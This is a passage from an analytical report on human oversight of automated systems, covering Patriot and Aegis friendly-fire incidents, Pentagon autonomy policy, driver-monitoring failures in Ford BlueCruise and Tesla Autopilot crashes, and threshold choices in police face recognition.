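In some of the 2003 cases, according to Kahn and colleagues, Patriot was in semiautomatic mode and a person confirmed an engagement of a wrongly identified track. If Hawley is right about the mode in the F-18 case, the Tornado is the only case this can describe. The person who confirmed that engagement had seconds to decide, with the system's own classification as the main evidence. Confirmation under those conditions adds little protection, and the same problem arises when people routinely approve the actions of AI agents. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. He complains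 that officials have treated the legal requirement for "positive human control" as met by little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot, barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval for each shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so this effectively took Patriot out of the war. Hawley considers it lucky that no more missiles came. The restriction prevented another friendly-fire shot but would have left the people Patriot was protecting exposed to a real attack.

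### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian fighter. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had suggested that an attack might come that weekend. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark.

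Aegis recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. This error falls in what Norman calls the gulf of evaluation, the gap between a system's actual state and the user's understanding of it. Giving Aegis fewer decisions would not have corrected the error, because the crew would have made those decisions while still believing the aircraft was descending.

Published accounts disagree about what information Aegis gave the crew. Kahn and her co-authors write that it correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and that the crew did not seem to recognise this. Puscas writes that a poorly designed display led to the airliner being taken for a fighter, and that too much confidence in Aegis stopped the crew from challenging its identification. The two accounts cannot both be right, because a crew that trusted an identification of "civilian" too much would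 not have fired.

The claim about a civilian identification is doubtful if it means that the screen showed the word "civilian" or a symbol for it. Kahn and her co-authors list the Aegis identities as friend, unknown and hostile, and none of these means "civilian airliner". Their source for the claim is a 2018 article in *Proceedings*, a naval magazine, rather than the Navy's 1988 investigation. They may mean that the data Aegis had collected fitted a civilian flight, but someone would still have had to put the data together and draw that conclusion during a battle.

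A correct altitude can still mislead an operator. If a screen gives height only as a number, the operator has to compare two readings, and be sure that both belong to the same track, to tell whether the aircraft is climbing. An operator who looks up the wrong track number gets a correct altitude for some other aircraft. Puscas blames an overly complex display for the impression of a descent, but neither account describes the screen closely enough to show which mistake the crew made.

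Kahn and her co-authors acknowledge in a note that the Navy's later research on decisions under stress identified the Aegis interface as a source of error. That research linked the interface to confirmation bias, the habit of reading new information as support for what one already believes. A crew expecting an attack could easily have read ambiguous numbers as showing a fighter diving at the ship.

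### Training or displays?

Kahn and colleagues attribute the contrast between the two systems to how the Army arranged its training and guidance to favour the system's decisions, while the Navy favoured people's. In Aegis, several qualified sailors work on identifying a track, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A Navy training manual also warns that the IFF equipment may not be working properly.

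Patriot's own history is better evidence for this explanation than the comparison with Aegis. Automatic mode was available from the start, but the Army's advice about it changed from "do not use" to "default". In 1984, crews did not rely on the mode just because it was available. The Army had a practical reason to change its advice, since Patriot now also had to shoot down ballistic missiles, but the Army extended the habits suited to that job much too widely.

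The evidence about the Navy is weaker. The training manual dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes shot down the airliner, so it cannot show how that crew had learned to use Aegis. Its advice is also less cautious than it first seems. When time is short, crews are supposed to assume that any contact that has not given the correct IFF reply is an enemy. A crew following that rule could shoot down an airliner even if it distrusted its equipment.

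There is also good evidence that the displays contributed to the Patriot incidents. A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, attributed the incidents to a chain of human and machine failures. Kahn and her co-authors report that the board found fault with Patriot's displays and software as well as its operating philosophy and protocols. The F-18 case suggests that a better display could have warned the tactical director that an automatic shot would follow as soon as a launcher was ready, though nobody can know whether he would have noticed the warning.

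The Army's experience after 2003 also does not show which of the two explanations is right. The Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added more oversight of decisions to fire, included similar incidents in training, and taught operators to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reports that courses did not become much longer, and that the Army still moved people to other jobs before they were truly proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 kept occurring in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script. Modest changes to training were therefore not enough, but this does not show that better displays would have been.

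A few accidents cannot show how much design and training each mattered, because the Army and Navy differed in their missions, staffing, training and equipment. A fair test would vary either the display or the crews' training and keep the other the same. But the F-18 shootdown is hard to explain by design or training alone, because the system had a mode that could fire on a false track without an operator's approval, and the Army had made that mode routine and left a commander unsure when it was on.

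The comparison also does not show that Aegis's finer settings made its crews safer. The worst Aegis accident happened because the crew had mistaken beliefs about the aircraft, and choosing different rules would not have helped them see that it was climbing.

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, extends the organisational argument. She argues that the main risks of military AI come from how people use it, and that armed forces are well placed to manage these risks because they control their users' training and procedures. She also points out that human control can make things worse. Navy F-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the computer sets the aircraft's angle more reliably than they can. This is a fair point, but a catapult launch is a narrow and well-understood task, unlike identifying an unknown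 aircraft in a war, and Patriot's automatic mode failed in cases that its rules did not handle well.

### What the Pentagon requires of an interface

The main US policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09. Its 2012 version, which Puscas quotes, required the interface to be readily understandable to trained operators, to provide "traceable feedback on system status", and to offer clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The last two requirements are directly relevant to the F-18 case, in which the tactical director was wrong about the status of the batteries.

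The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the 2012 version. Its stated aims include making failures less likely and limiting their consequences. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains that the directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase with no agreed definition. The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it can engage only targets an operator has selected, and autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself once activated. An intermediate category covers autonomous weapons that an operator supervises and can stop.

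A single switch can move a weapon from one category to another. Patriot needs a person's approval to fire in semiautomatic mode, but in automatic mode it can fire unless a person intervenes. Just Security gives a newer example, the Altius drones made by the American defence company Anduril. They can reportedly carry out a whole mission themselves, but operators have used them with a person making the final decision on each target. Operators therefore need to know how a weapon is set as well as what it can do.

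CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered another update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, but there was no public sign of a revised text by early December.

Other guidance already points towards more automation. The Pentagon revised its doctrine for choosing targets in April 2026, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The revised doctrine describes people initiating actions today, and future systems in which AI initiates them while people monitor. This change is roughly the step from Patriot's semiautomatic mode to its automatic one. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always "in the loop" for critical operational decisions.

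People are bad at the monitoring part of the job. After the 2003 shootdowns, the general in charge of Patriot training asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and Hawley answers that nobody can reliably do it.

### What a better interface could do

According to Puscas, an interface can support human control mainly by letting operators monitor what a weapon is doing and override it or switch it off. For this to work, operators must be able to observe the system's state, predict its behaviour and influence it. In the F-18 case, the tactical director could influence the launchers but did not predict what they would do. Operators facing the Tornado track could in theory veto the shot, but they had little chance to find out in ten seconds whether they should.

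Some proposals Puscas reviews aim to keep operators alert. An interface might have them search for particular objects or investigate anomalies, or send messages that prompt them to check the system. She is cautious about how much this can achieve. One expert she interviewed said that when something happens suddenly after a long quiet period, people struggle to make sense of it "no matter how good the interface is". Puscas also argues that a good display cannot make up for poor training, because operators need an accurate mental model of the system before they start using it.

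She also warns that officials may take "readily understandable" to mean "simple". Many specialists believe that a simpler screen hides a system's complexity without reducing it. A Patriot display that showed only whether the launchers were ready would be very easy to read, but it would leave out the engagement mode, and nobody could tell what "ready" would lead to without knowing that mode.

Commanders can also set limits before a weapon is used, such as which types of target it may attack, where and for how long. These limits do not depend on anyone's attention at the critical moment. But a limit on the type of target works only if the system can recognise that type. The batteries that shot down the F-18 were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and their system had identified the jet as one.

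## Why do drivers misjudge driver assistance?

Partial driving automation steers a car and controls its speed, while the driver watches the road and takes over when the system cannot handle a situation. The car industry calls this Level 2, on a scale from 0 to 5. Ordinary drivers have to stay alert while a machine works well almost all the time, a job that Hawley thought no Patriot crew could do reliably. Their only training may be an owner's manual or a demonstration at a dealership.

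### Two crashes with Ford's BlueCruise

Two crashes in early 2024 killed three people and led to the NTSB's report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026). In each crash, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling over 70 mph hit a stationary vehicle at night. The driver was using the hands-free mode of BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system, and neither the driver nor the car braked or swerved.

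In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane of a highway and killed the Honda's driver. The man driving the Ford had been following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. In Philadelphia eight days later, another Ford was doing 72 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. It hit the car of a man who had stopped to help the driver of a broken-down vehicle, and both men died. The Ford's driver was impaired by alcohol and was probably also using her phone.

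BlueCruise has two modes, and the instrument panel shows a different icon for each.

| | Hands-required mode | Hands-free mode |
|---|---|---|
| Where it works | Most roads with suitable lane markings | Certain highways that Ford has designated and mapped |
| What the car monitors | The driver's gaze and force on the steering wheel | The driver's gaze |
| Highest cruising speed | 113 mph | 80 mph |

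The car can change modes by itself. BlueCruise, for example, switches from hands-free to hands-required mode if the driver accelerates past 80 mph. Airline pilots often missed automatic changes like this, but the San Antonio driver seems to have noticed them. Earlier in the trip, BlueCruise twice switched from hands-free to hands-required and displayed an alert, and each time the car sensed his hands on the wheel within two seconds.

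The evidence points to too much reliance on what the car could do. Ford designed the cruise control not to slow down for a stationary vehicle at speeds above 65 mph unless the sensors have already detected that vehicle moving. This is because the sensors can misidentify a sign or a bridge as a stopped car at long range, and braking hard for no reason is dangerous too. Automatic emergency braking is a separate system without this cut-off, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems to react to a stationary car in conditions like these.

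The owner's manual includes warnings that the cruise control does not prevent collisions and that the car may fail to detect unlit vehicles at night, but it leaves out the 65 mph rule. A driver whose car has slowed smoothly behind moving traffic hundreds of times could easily expect it to slow for a stopped car too.

The NTSB nevertheless concluded that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in either crash. It argues that experience can make drivers less careful, because after many uneventful miles on straight, quiet roads they learn that the car can handle them and stop watching. Their mental model is right about every situation they have met. This is plausible, but nobody knows how the San Antonio driver expected the car to respond to a stopped vehicle, because he declined the NTSB's requests for an interview.

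### What the attention monitor counted as attention

A camera on the steering column follows the driver's eyes and head. If the driver looks away from the road for five seconds straight, the car displays a warning, usually with a chime. The warnings then become more urgent, and eventually the car brakes. But even a 0.2-second glance at the road resets the timer.

In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1 seconds. After each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. His eyes were off the road for four seconds in total, and in those four seconds the car covered about 440 feet. The driver monitor rated him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. According to Ford's notes of a later conversation, he thought he had definitely been paying attention.

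Each of those looks at the screen was shorter than two seconds, the longest single glance away from the road that US guidelines for in-car devices recommend, but they were dangerous because there were so many. The NTSB calculates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That total includes two looks, 29 and 8 seconds before impact, that were long enough to trigger alerts.

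In the Philadelphia crash, the monitor recorded five seconds of unbroken attention to the windshield. An image from its camera two seconds before the crash showed the driver facing forward and holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators had another driver in the same position in a similar car look at a phone held at the top of the wheel, first upright and then sideways. The monitor always recorded him as looking through the windshield, because the camera could not see anything between the top of the wheel and the glass.

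### Settings that left the risk to the driver

Ford let drivers use BlueCruise with automatic emergency braking switched off, although the braking comes back on whenever the car restarts. Neither driver in the crashes had switched it off, so this setting did not contribute to them. The NTSB still objected to the setting because it removes a layer of protection when the driver is likely to be paying less attention.

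An optional version of cruise control, which reads speed limits from road signs and maps and adjusts the car's speed to match, mattered more than the first setting. Drivers could use BlueCruise without it, or set it to allow up to 20 mph over the limit. The cars do not record whether it is on, but the Philadelphia car was going faster than 65 mph in a 45 mph zone, which is more than the feature would have allowed, so investigators inferred that it was off. The NTSB thought that at a lower speed the car would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or to reduce the force of the crash. Switching the feature on would not have helped much if it was set to allow 20 mph over the limit.

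Ford's approach lets drivers take responsibility for their own speed. But to choose a safe tolerance, a driver needs to know how well the car detects stopped vehicles in the dark at that speed, which Ford can judge much better than the driver can. The NTSB says that expecting drivers to understand such limits while also weighing the risks of speeding is an ineffective safety strategy.

Defaults also matter when drivers never open a menu. Ford supplied the cars with automatic emergency calling switched off. After the San Antonio crash, the police received no call from the car, probably because nobody had turned the feature on.

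### Driver error and design

In its formal statements of probable cause, the NTSB lists the drivers' behavior first. It attributed the San Antonio crash to the driver's distraction, which stemmed from over-reliance on BlueCruise. The car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda contributed, as did the Honda's position in the road. The Honda's driver may have stopped there because he was impaired by alcohol, since his blood alcohol level was about four times the level at which Texas law presumes impairment.

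The NTSB attributed the Philadelphia crash to alcohol impairment, possibly made worse by cannabis, and to distraction and misuse of the automation. Contributing factors were speeding and Ford's failure to integrate speed control properly with BlueCruise.

Neither statement mentions the attention monitor. The NTSB criticised it at length in its findings, but did not conclude that a better one would have prevented either crash. In San Antonio, an alert eight seconds before impact did not keep the driver's eyes on the road for long. CBT News, a car industry outlet, reports that the NTSB thought both crashes would still have happened with an updated version of BlueCruise.

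In a statement carried by ArcaMax, Ford said that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that alcohol was a key factor. It promised to consider the recommendations seriously. Ford's point about alcohol applies to its driver in Philadelphia, but police in San Antonio found no sign that the Ford driver there was intoxicated. The NTSB mainly criticized how the system behaved when it was working as Ford intended, so the absence of equipment failures doesn't answer that criticism.

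### Tesla's Autopilot recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, had already made a similar criticism of Tesla. For NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), investigators reviewed 956 reported crashes of cars with Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system. They set aside 489, mostly because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. The other 467 fell into three groups:

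| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to avoid or hit less hard | 211 |
| The car left the road after the driver switched off automatic steering by accident | 111 |
| The car left the road in slippery conditions | 145 |

The 111 crashes after accidental disengagement are the most likely to involve mode confusion, since a driver who does not notice that the system has disengaged will expect the car to keep steering. Drivers who crashed on slippery roads may instead have misunderstood where the system works, because Tesla recommended against using it in such conditions.

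NHTSA concluded that Autopilot made drivers confident because it was easy to switch on and took a lot of control, but that it did little to keep them engaged. This left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do. At least 13 fatal crashes apparently involved misuse that Tesla could have foreseen. NHTSA relied on crash records, vehicle tests, comparisons with other makers' cars and expert assessment, so it inferred drivers' expectations mainly from their behavior. Some of those drivers may have known the system's limits and ignored them.

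These numbers are not evidence that Teslas are more dangerous than other cars. The NTSB found that Tesla filed about 85 per cent of all reports to NHTSA of crashes involving partial automation between July 2021 and December 2025, largely because its cars transmit crash data to the company. Ford, by contrast, learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum.

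In December 2023 Tesla recalled all its models with Autopilot, about two million vehicles, and acknowledged that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. It issued a software update intended to make warnings more effective and reduce mode confusion. According to Teslarati, a news site about Tesla, the update could also suspend drivers from using automatic steering if they repeatedly failed to show that they were driving responsibly.

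By January 2026, almost 99 per cent of the cars had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but that figure does not show whether the update worked. NHTSA had doubted this from the start, and it opened a new inquiry, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), after 20 further crashes. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse it, so the people most inclined to misuse Autopilot could avoid some of the protection.

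PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that NHTSA's testers covered the camera inside the car and found no difference in when the warnings began between the old and updated software. NHTSA does not appear to have closed its inquiry into the recall.

A separate investigation covers how Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system, warns drivers when its cameras cannot see well. In the crashes that NHTSA (2026) reviewed, the system either failed to detect that common road conditions had impaired its view or did not alert the driver until just before impact. In each crash, it had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Even an attentive driver who saw the other vehicle might not have known that the system was not tracking it.

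### What drivers believe their cars can do

Direct evidence about drivers' beliefs comes from a 2024 survey by Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. As the NTSB reports, they asked owners of cars from three manufacturers how they used partial automation. Among owners of one make, 52 per cent were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 12 per cent for another. Owners who were more comfortable with this also reported doing more non-driving activities. Owners of all three makes thought these activities were safer with the system on than when driving themselves.

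Part of the difference may come from how companies name and advertise their systems. Storyfa's *Tesla Autopilot Was Uniquely Risky—and May Still Be*, a repost of a 2024 WIRED article, reports that California regulators accused Tesla of misleading people into thinking that cars with Autopilot and Full Self-Driving could drive themselves. Tesla responded that the state had implicitly approved the Autopilot name by not objecting to it for years. Even if that is a good legal defence, it doesn't show what the name led buyers to believe. The IIHS survey can't isolate the effect of the names either, because the three systems differed in many other ways.

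How the car drives also affects what people expect of it. The NTSB cites research by Reagan and colleagues (2025), who found that drivers engaged in considerably more non-driving activity with a manufacturer's later systems, which could steer for longer without interruption, than with its earlier ones. NHTSA found that Autopilot resisted drivers' attempts to steer more than competing systems did, which discourages drivers from taking part in the driving. A car that steers smoothly for an hour and resists correction seems not to need the driver's help, regardless of the instructions in its manual.

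### Measuring mode confusion in cars

A driver's confusion about the mode is hard to observe directly. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025), written for the Dutch research organisation TNO, reviews options that include asking drivers what they think the car is doing, timing how quickly they take over, and recording their eye movements or heart rate. The results of each method have other possible explanations. For example, a slow response may come from tiredness, and a raised heart rate from stress about traffic. Kurpiers and colleagues (2020) therefore combined a questionnaire about what drivers knew with measures of where they looked and how they drove. This can distinguish a driver who never learned the rules from one who knows them but has not noticed which mode is on.

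Studies on real roads have found plenty of confusion among drivers. Endsley (2017) recorded six months of driving a Tesla Model S, and mode confusion was her most frequent problem. The lever for cruise control and automatic steering was directly below the turn signal lever, so several times the car sped up when she meant to change lanes. Wilson and colleagues (2020) found that some drivers thought the car was steering when it was only controlling speed, or doing neither. Often they discovered the mistake only when a researcher pointed it out or the car did something unexpected. One man noticed that a large blue icon was missing from the display only after he realised he was having to steer. None of this confusion led to danger, but the drivers were taking part in a study and had reason to be careful.

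Van der Ploeg and colleagues also tested a BMW 740d, using an approach similar to Degani and Heymann's. They mapped the car's modes and the transitions between them from the owner's manual, listed what a driver might miss or misread at each step, and then drove the car to check. They used the framework of SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"), an international standard for hazards that arise even when nothing has broken.

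BMW's manual misled even the researchers. It describes hands-free assistance as "automatically offered" when conditions are right, which they took to mean that the car would switch it on. In fact, the display showed that the mode was ready, and the car activated it only when the driver let go of the wheel. Letting go at any other time would break the requirements of the hands-on mode, so drivers needed a small message on the dashboard to know whether they could let go.

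The more worrying case involved BMW's Personal Pilot, a Level 3 system that does all the driving in slow highway traffic. The driver can do something else but must take control when asked. During one test, the traffic ahead sped up a few seconds after the system came on, and the car signalled the driver to take over. He pressed the accelerator to the floor, but it had no effect until he gripped the steering wheel, which he was only touching lightly. Speeding up was a sensible way to take control, since the car was well placed in its lane and a gap was opening ahead. Other drivers had no difficulty with the same handover when they didn't urgently need to accelerate.

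On another occasion the display showed that Personal Pilot was "ending soon", without a countdown. The driver took this as an early reminder, but a loud takeover request followed. He was watching the road and responded promptly, but someone reading emails might have assumed there was more time.

These observations come from a few drives in one car, and the researchers did not estimate how often such misunderstandings occur or how much harm they might cause. They may also have missed some problems, since the accelerator case depended on traffic speeding up at the wrong moment.

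### What the rules require

Some of these problems come from the rules. The BMW ignored the accelerator because UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, allows the accelerator to end automation only if the driver is also holding the wheel. This prevents drivers from switching the system off by pressing the pedal accidentally. Van der Ploeg and colleagues suggest that a car could follow the rule and still sound a prompt to hold the wheel. A separate rule, Regulation 171, covers driver assistance such as BMW's hands-free mode, in which the driver must keep watching the road.

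Since 2024, the European Union has required new models to have systems that warn distracted drivers, and since July 2026 the requirement has covered all new vehicles. These systems must monitor the driver's gaze whether or not the automation is on. Euro NCAP, which gives cars safety ratings, sets more detailed tests for its top scores. Those tests are not legal requirements and did not apply to the 2022 Fords, but the comparison shows that whether a driver counts as attentive depends heavily on how attention is defined.

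| | The Ford monitor | Euro NCAP's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Longest unbroken look away before a warning | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not added up | Detected at a total of 10 seconds in any 30 |
| Look at the road needed to reset the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone at the top of the steering wheel | Counted as looking at the road | Detected as phone use |

The San Antonio driver met Euro NCAP's definition of distraction because he looked away for at least 14 of the last 30 seconds and his last three glances at the road each lasted well under two seconds.

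When the NTSB reported in March 2026, the United States had no equivalent federal standard for driver monitoring and no guidelines on which safety features must stay on during partial automation. Its main relevant advance was a new standard for automatic emergency braking, which covers stationary vehicles at highway speeds and at night. The NTSB, which can only recommend changes, asked NHTSA to require monitors that add up short glances and distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road. It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and to set speed tolerances that account for the system's abilities and the road.

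### Does tighter monitoring change what drivers believe?

A monitor that warns sooner gives drivers less time to look away, whatever they believe about the car. Drivers may also learn from the warnings that they need to watch the road. But the warnings don't include the reason, and a driver who thinks the car will brake for anything in its path may treat them as a nuisance. In a 2025 study of drivers using systems that required hands on the wheel, Mueller and colleagues found that the cars issued a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, so drivers were still taking their hands off despite frequent reminders.

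Watching the road is also not enough if the driver expects the car to act. The NTSB cites work by Victor and colleagues (2018) on drivers who saw a hazard ahead but relied on the automation to deal with it. An eye tracker would correctly record such a driver as looking at the road. Rules that cap the speed or keep emergency braking on would still help, because they do not depend on the driver's beliefs, but they would not change those beliefs.

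The NTSB prefers designs that keep drivers involved in driving. It cites Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024), who studied systems that let the driver share the steering. These systems hold the centre of the lane less precisely, and drivers can feel the imperfection, so they stay more engaged. This comes closer to correcting the false belief, because drivers learn the system's limits from how the car moves throughout the trip. The benefit applies only to systems that require hands on the wheel, so it would not have helped either of the drivers using hands-free BlueCruise.

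## What happens when users set the threshold for a match or an alert?

A driver who lets BlueCruise exceed the speed limit chooses a speed without knowing how well the car detects stopped vehicles at that speed. Similarly, police forces and hospitals that use software to score faces or patients decide how high a score must be before the software reports a match or raises an alarm, often without knowing the error rates at that threshold.

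### How a threshold works

Face recognition software scores the similarity of two photographs and reports a match if the score is above the threshold. A high threshold causes missed matches because two pictures of the same person can look quite different, while a low one causes false matches because different people can look alike.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives detailed figures on this trade-off. The laboratory tested the Cognitec software that British police use to search custody photographs. It ran 3,513 searches for people whose photograph was in a database of about 180,000 images, and 3,914 for people whose photograph was not.

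| Threshold | Right person found, per 1,000 searches for someone in the database | Wrong person returned, per 1,000 searches for someone who is absent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 919 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 974 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 990 | 27 |
| 0.75 | 995 | 131 |
| 0.70 | 998 | 326 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 finds about seven more people per 100 searches where there is someone to find, and adds about three false results per 100 searches where there is no one to find. Lowering it again to 0.70 finds less than one more person and adds 30 false results per 100 searches of each kind.

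An officer cannot tell from these rates alone how likely a particular match is to be right, because that also depends on how often the person being searched for is in the database. If the right person is there in 500 of 1,000 searches at a threshold of 0.80, the software finds 495 and returns a wrong person in about 14 of the other searches, so roughly 3 per cent of the results are wrong. If the right person is there in only 100 searches at the same threshold, it finds 99 and returns a wrong person in about 24 of the other 900, so about one result in five is wrong.

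Users can easily misread a score of 0.80 as an 80 per cent chance of a match. The scale also differs between products. Amazon's scores run from 0 to 100, while useful thresholds for one algorithm from the French company Idemia are in the thousands.

An operator who adds names to a list without changing the threshold should also expect more false matches. Computer Weekly reports the laboratory's results for another product, made by the Japanese firm NEC. At a fixed threshold of 0.6, it produced one false match in 60,000 with a list of 1,000 faces, and one in 6,000 with a list of 10,000.

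### Three ways to show the results

*About-Face*, by POGO (a US group that monitors government), describes three common displays. They differ most when the person in the photograph is not in the database.

| Display | What the operator sees if the person is absent |
|---|---|
| Ranked list without a cut-off | A full list of wrong people |
| Ranked list with a cut-off | An empty list, or only the wrong people who scored above the cut-off |
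| Single match | No match, or one wrong person |

A list without a cut-off works very well when the person is in the database. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, the first face on the list was the right one in 3,510 of 3,513 of these searches. But the software fills the list in the same way when the person is absent, so someone always ranks first. POGO compares this with an identity parade, where good practice is to warn the witness that the suspect may not be in the line. A cut-off gives the officer some of that warning because it allows the list to come back empty.

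Police mostly use the single match for live recognition, in which cameras scan a crowd and alert officers to anyone who resembles a person on a watchlist. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct at a threshold of 0.6. The ten false alerts were 0.0003 per cent of the faces scanned, which implies that the cameras scanned more than three million faces. An error rate of one in 1,000 is tolerable when a detective runs one search, but at this scale it would have produced over 3,000 false alerts and made the live system useless.

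### Amazon Rekognition

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Rekognition, a face recognition service that Amazon was selling to police. *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) explains that the ACLU searched 25,000 arrest photographs for every member of Congress, at a total cost of $12.33. Rekognition falsely matched 28 members. Nearly 40 per cent of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up about 20 per cent of Congress.

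The ACLU had left the threshold at Amazon's default of 80. *Amazon's facial recognition tool misidentified 28 members of Congress in ACLU test* (Suppe, 2018) described this as "80 percent certainty", the misreading that the scale encourages. Amazon objected to the setting in a reply excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*. The company called 80 per cent suitable for general purposes but wrong for public safety, where it recommended 99. In another statement, it had told police to use at least 95.

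Amazon's objection was fair, because the test did not measure how Rekognition performs at a 99 percent threshold. But Amazon's response also meant that it was selling police a product whose default threshold was wrong for police work, and that a customer who never changed it would get the ACLU's results.

The Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon, the only police customer Amazon had acknowledged, did not follow the advice either. A spokesperson told Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilise a confidence threshold." The office treated results as leads, and its policy barred investigators from taking enforcement action on a lead alone. One of its slides showed a correct match that had scored 96.03, which a threshold of 99 would have hidden. Biometric Update's *Oregon police using Amazon facial biometrics with suspect sketches and dead bodies* reports that more than 150 officers ran over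 1,000 searches in a year.

This looks like a deliberate choice that Amazon helped to make. According to POGO, Amazon worked with the office on its list without a cut-off, and privately encouraged police to use lower thresholds for investigations while publicly recommending high ones. Amazon also told Gizmodo that police who ignored the 99 per cent advice were not using Rekognition irresponsibly. That is hard to reconcile with Amazon's use of the same advice to dismiss the ACLU's test.

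In 2020 Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of face recognition in its Rekognition service, and it later kept the ban in place. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, still listed the ban in a description of the service as of October 2024. The ban covers only face matching by police in criminal investigations. When the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was using Rekognition, Amazon told Computer Weekly that the disclosure did not show a breach of the ban, because the service has many functions that do not involve faces.

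The advice on thresholds has also become more useful. AWS gives 95 as an example threshold for checking identities and 80 for sorting photographs, and tells customers to try different thresholds on their own labelled pairs of images. It also states, accurately, that whether two faces match is decided in the customer's process and not by Rekognition, but this leaves the hardest part of the job to the customer.

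### The Police National Database

British police run about 25,000 face searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Cognitec test. The policing minister said in a written answer to Parliament that the Home Office received early findings of possible bias in March 2024 (Jones, *Police*, 2026).

Wilding and Boffey, citing police documents, report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias that September. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates forces nationally, ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned possible matches fell from 56 per cent to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month. The police inspectorate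 later gave a different date, November 2024, for both the notice to chief constables and the reversal.

The size of the bias depends heavily on the threshold. This table shows how many of 1,000 searches with no true match would return at least one wrong person, based on the National Physical Laboratory's rates.

| Person in the photograph | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 510 | 55 | 6 | 0 |
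| Asian | 437 | 40 | 2 | 0 |
| White | 116 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Black women | 716 | 99 | 12 | 0 |
| White women | 149 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At a match threshold of 0.80, 1,000 searches for Black people would produce 55 false results, and 1,000 searches for white people would produce fewer than one. The gap is real, but the exact ratio is unreliable because the uncertainty in the figure for white people is as large as the figure itself. The ratio is also a poor guide to harm, because it is much smaller at 0.70, where false results are far more common for everyone.

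A false result puts the person the software wrongly lists at risk, not the person in the photograph. The two usually belong to the same demographic group.

A threshold of 0.90 removes the false matches but creates a different gap between racial groups. At that setting, the software missed 13 per cent of true matches for Black people, 9 per cent for white people and 2 per cent for Asian people.

None of these numbers shows how many false matches the police get. The test used good photographs and a database about a hundredth the size of the real one, and the Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in use. However, the Home Office states that at the operational setting the software finds a true match in over 99 per cent of searches. If that figure comes from the same test, the threshold must be about 0.80 or lower, because at 0.85 the rate was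 only 97.4 per cent.

The chiefs' council recorded that the higher threshold greatly reduced the bias but had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". On the laboratory's good photographs, moving from 0.80 to 0.90 would lose only about seven true matches in 100. But security camera pictures are often poor, which can lower the score of a true match, so the real loss may have been much larger. The fall from 56 per cent to 14 per cent does not show how many true matches were lost, since a "possible match" may be the wrong person. To judge the change, the police needed to know how many of the lost leads were correct.

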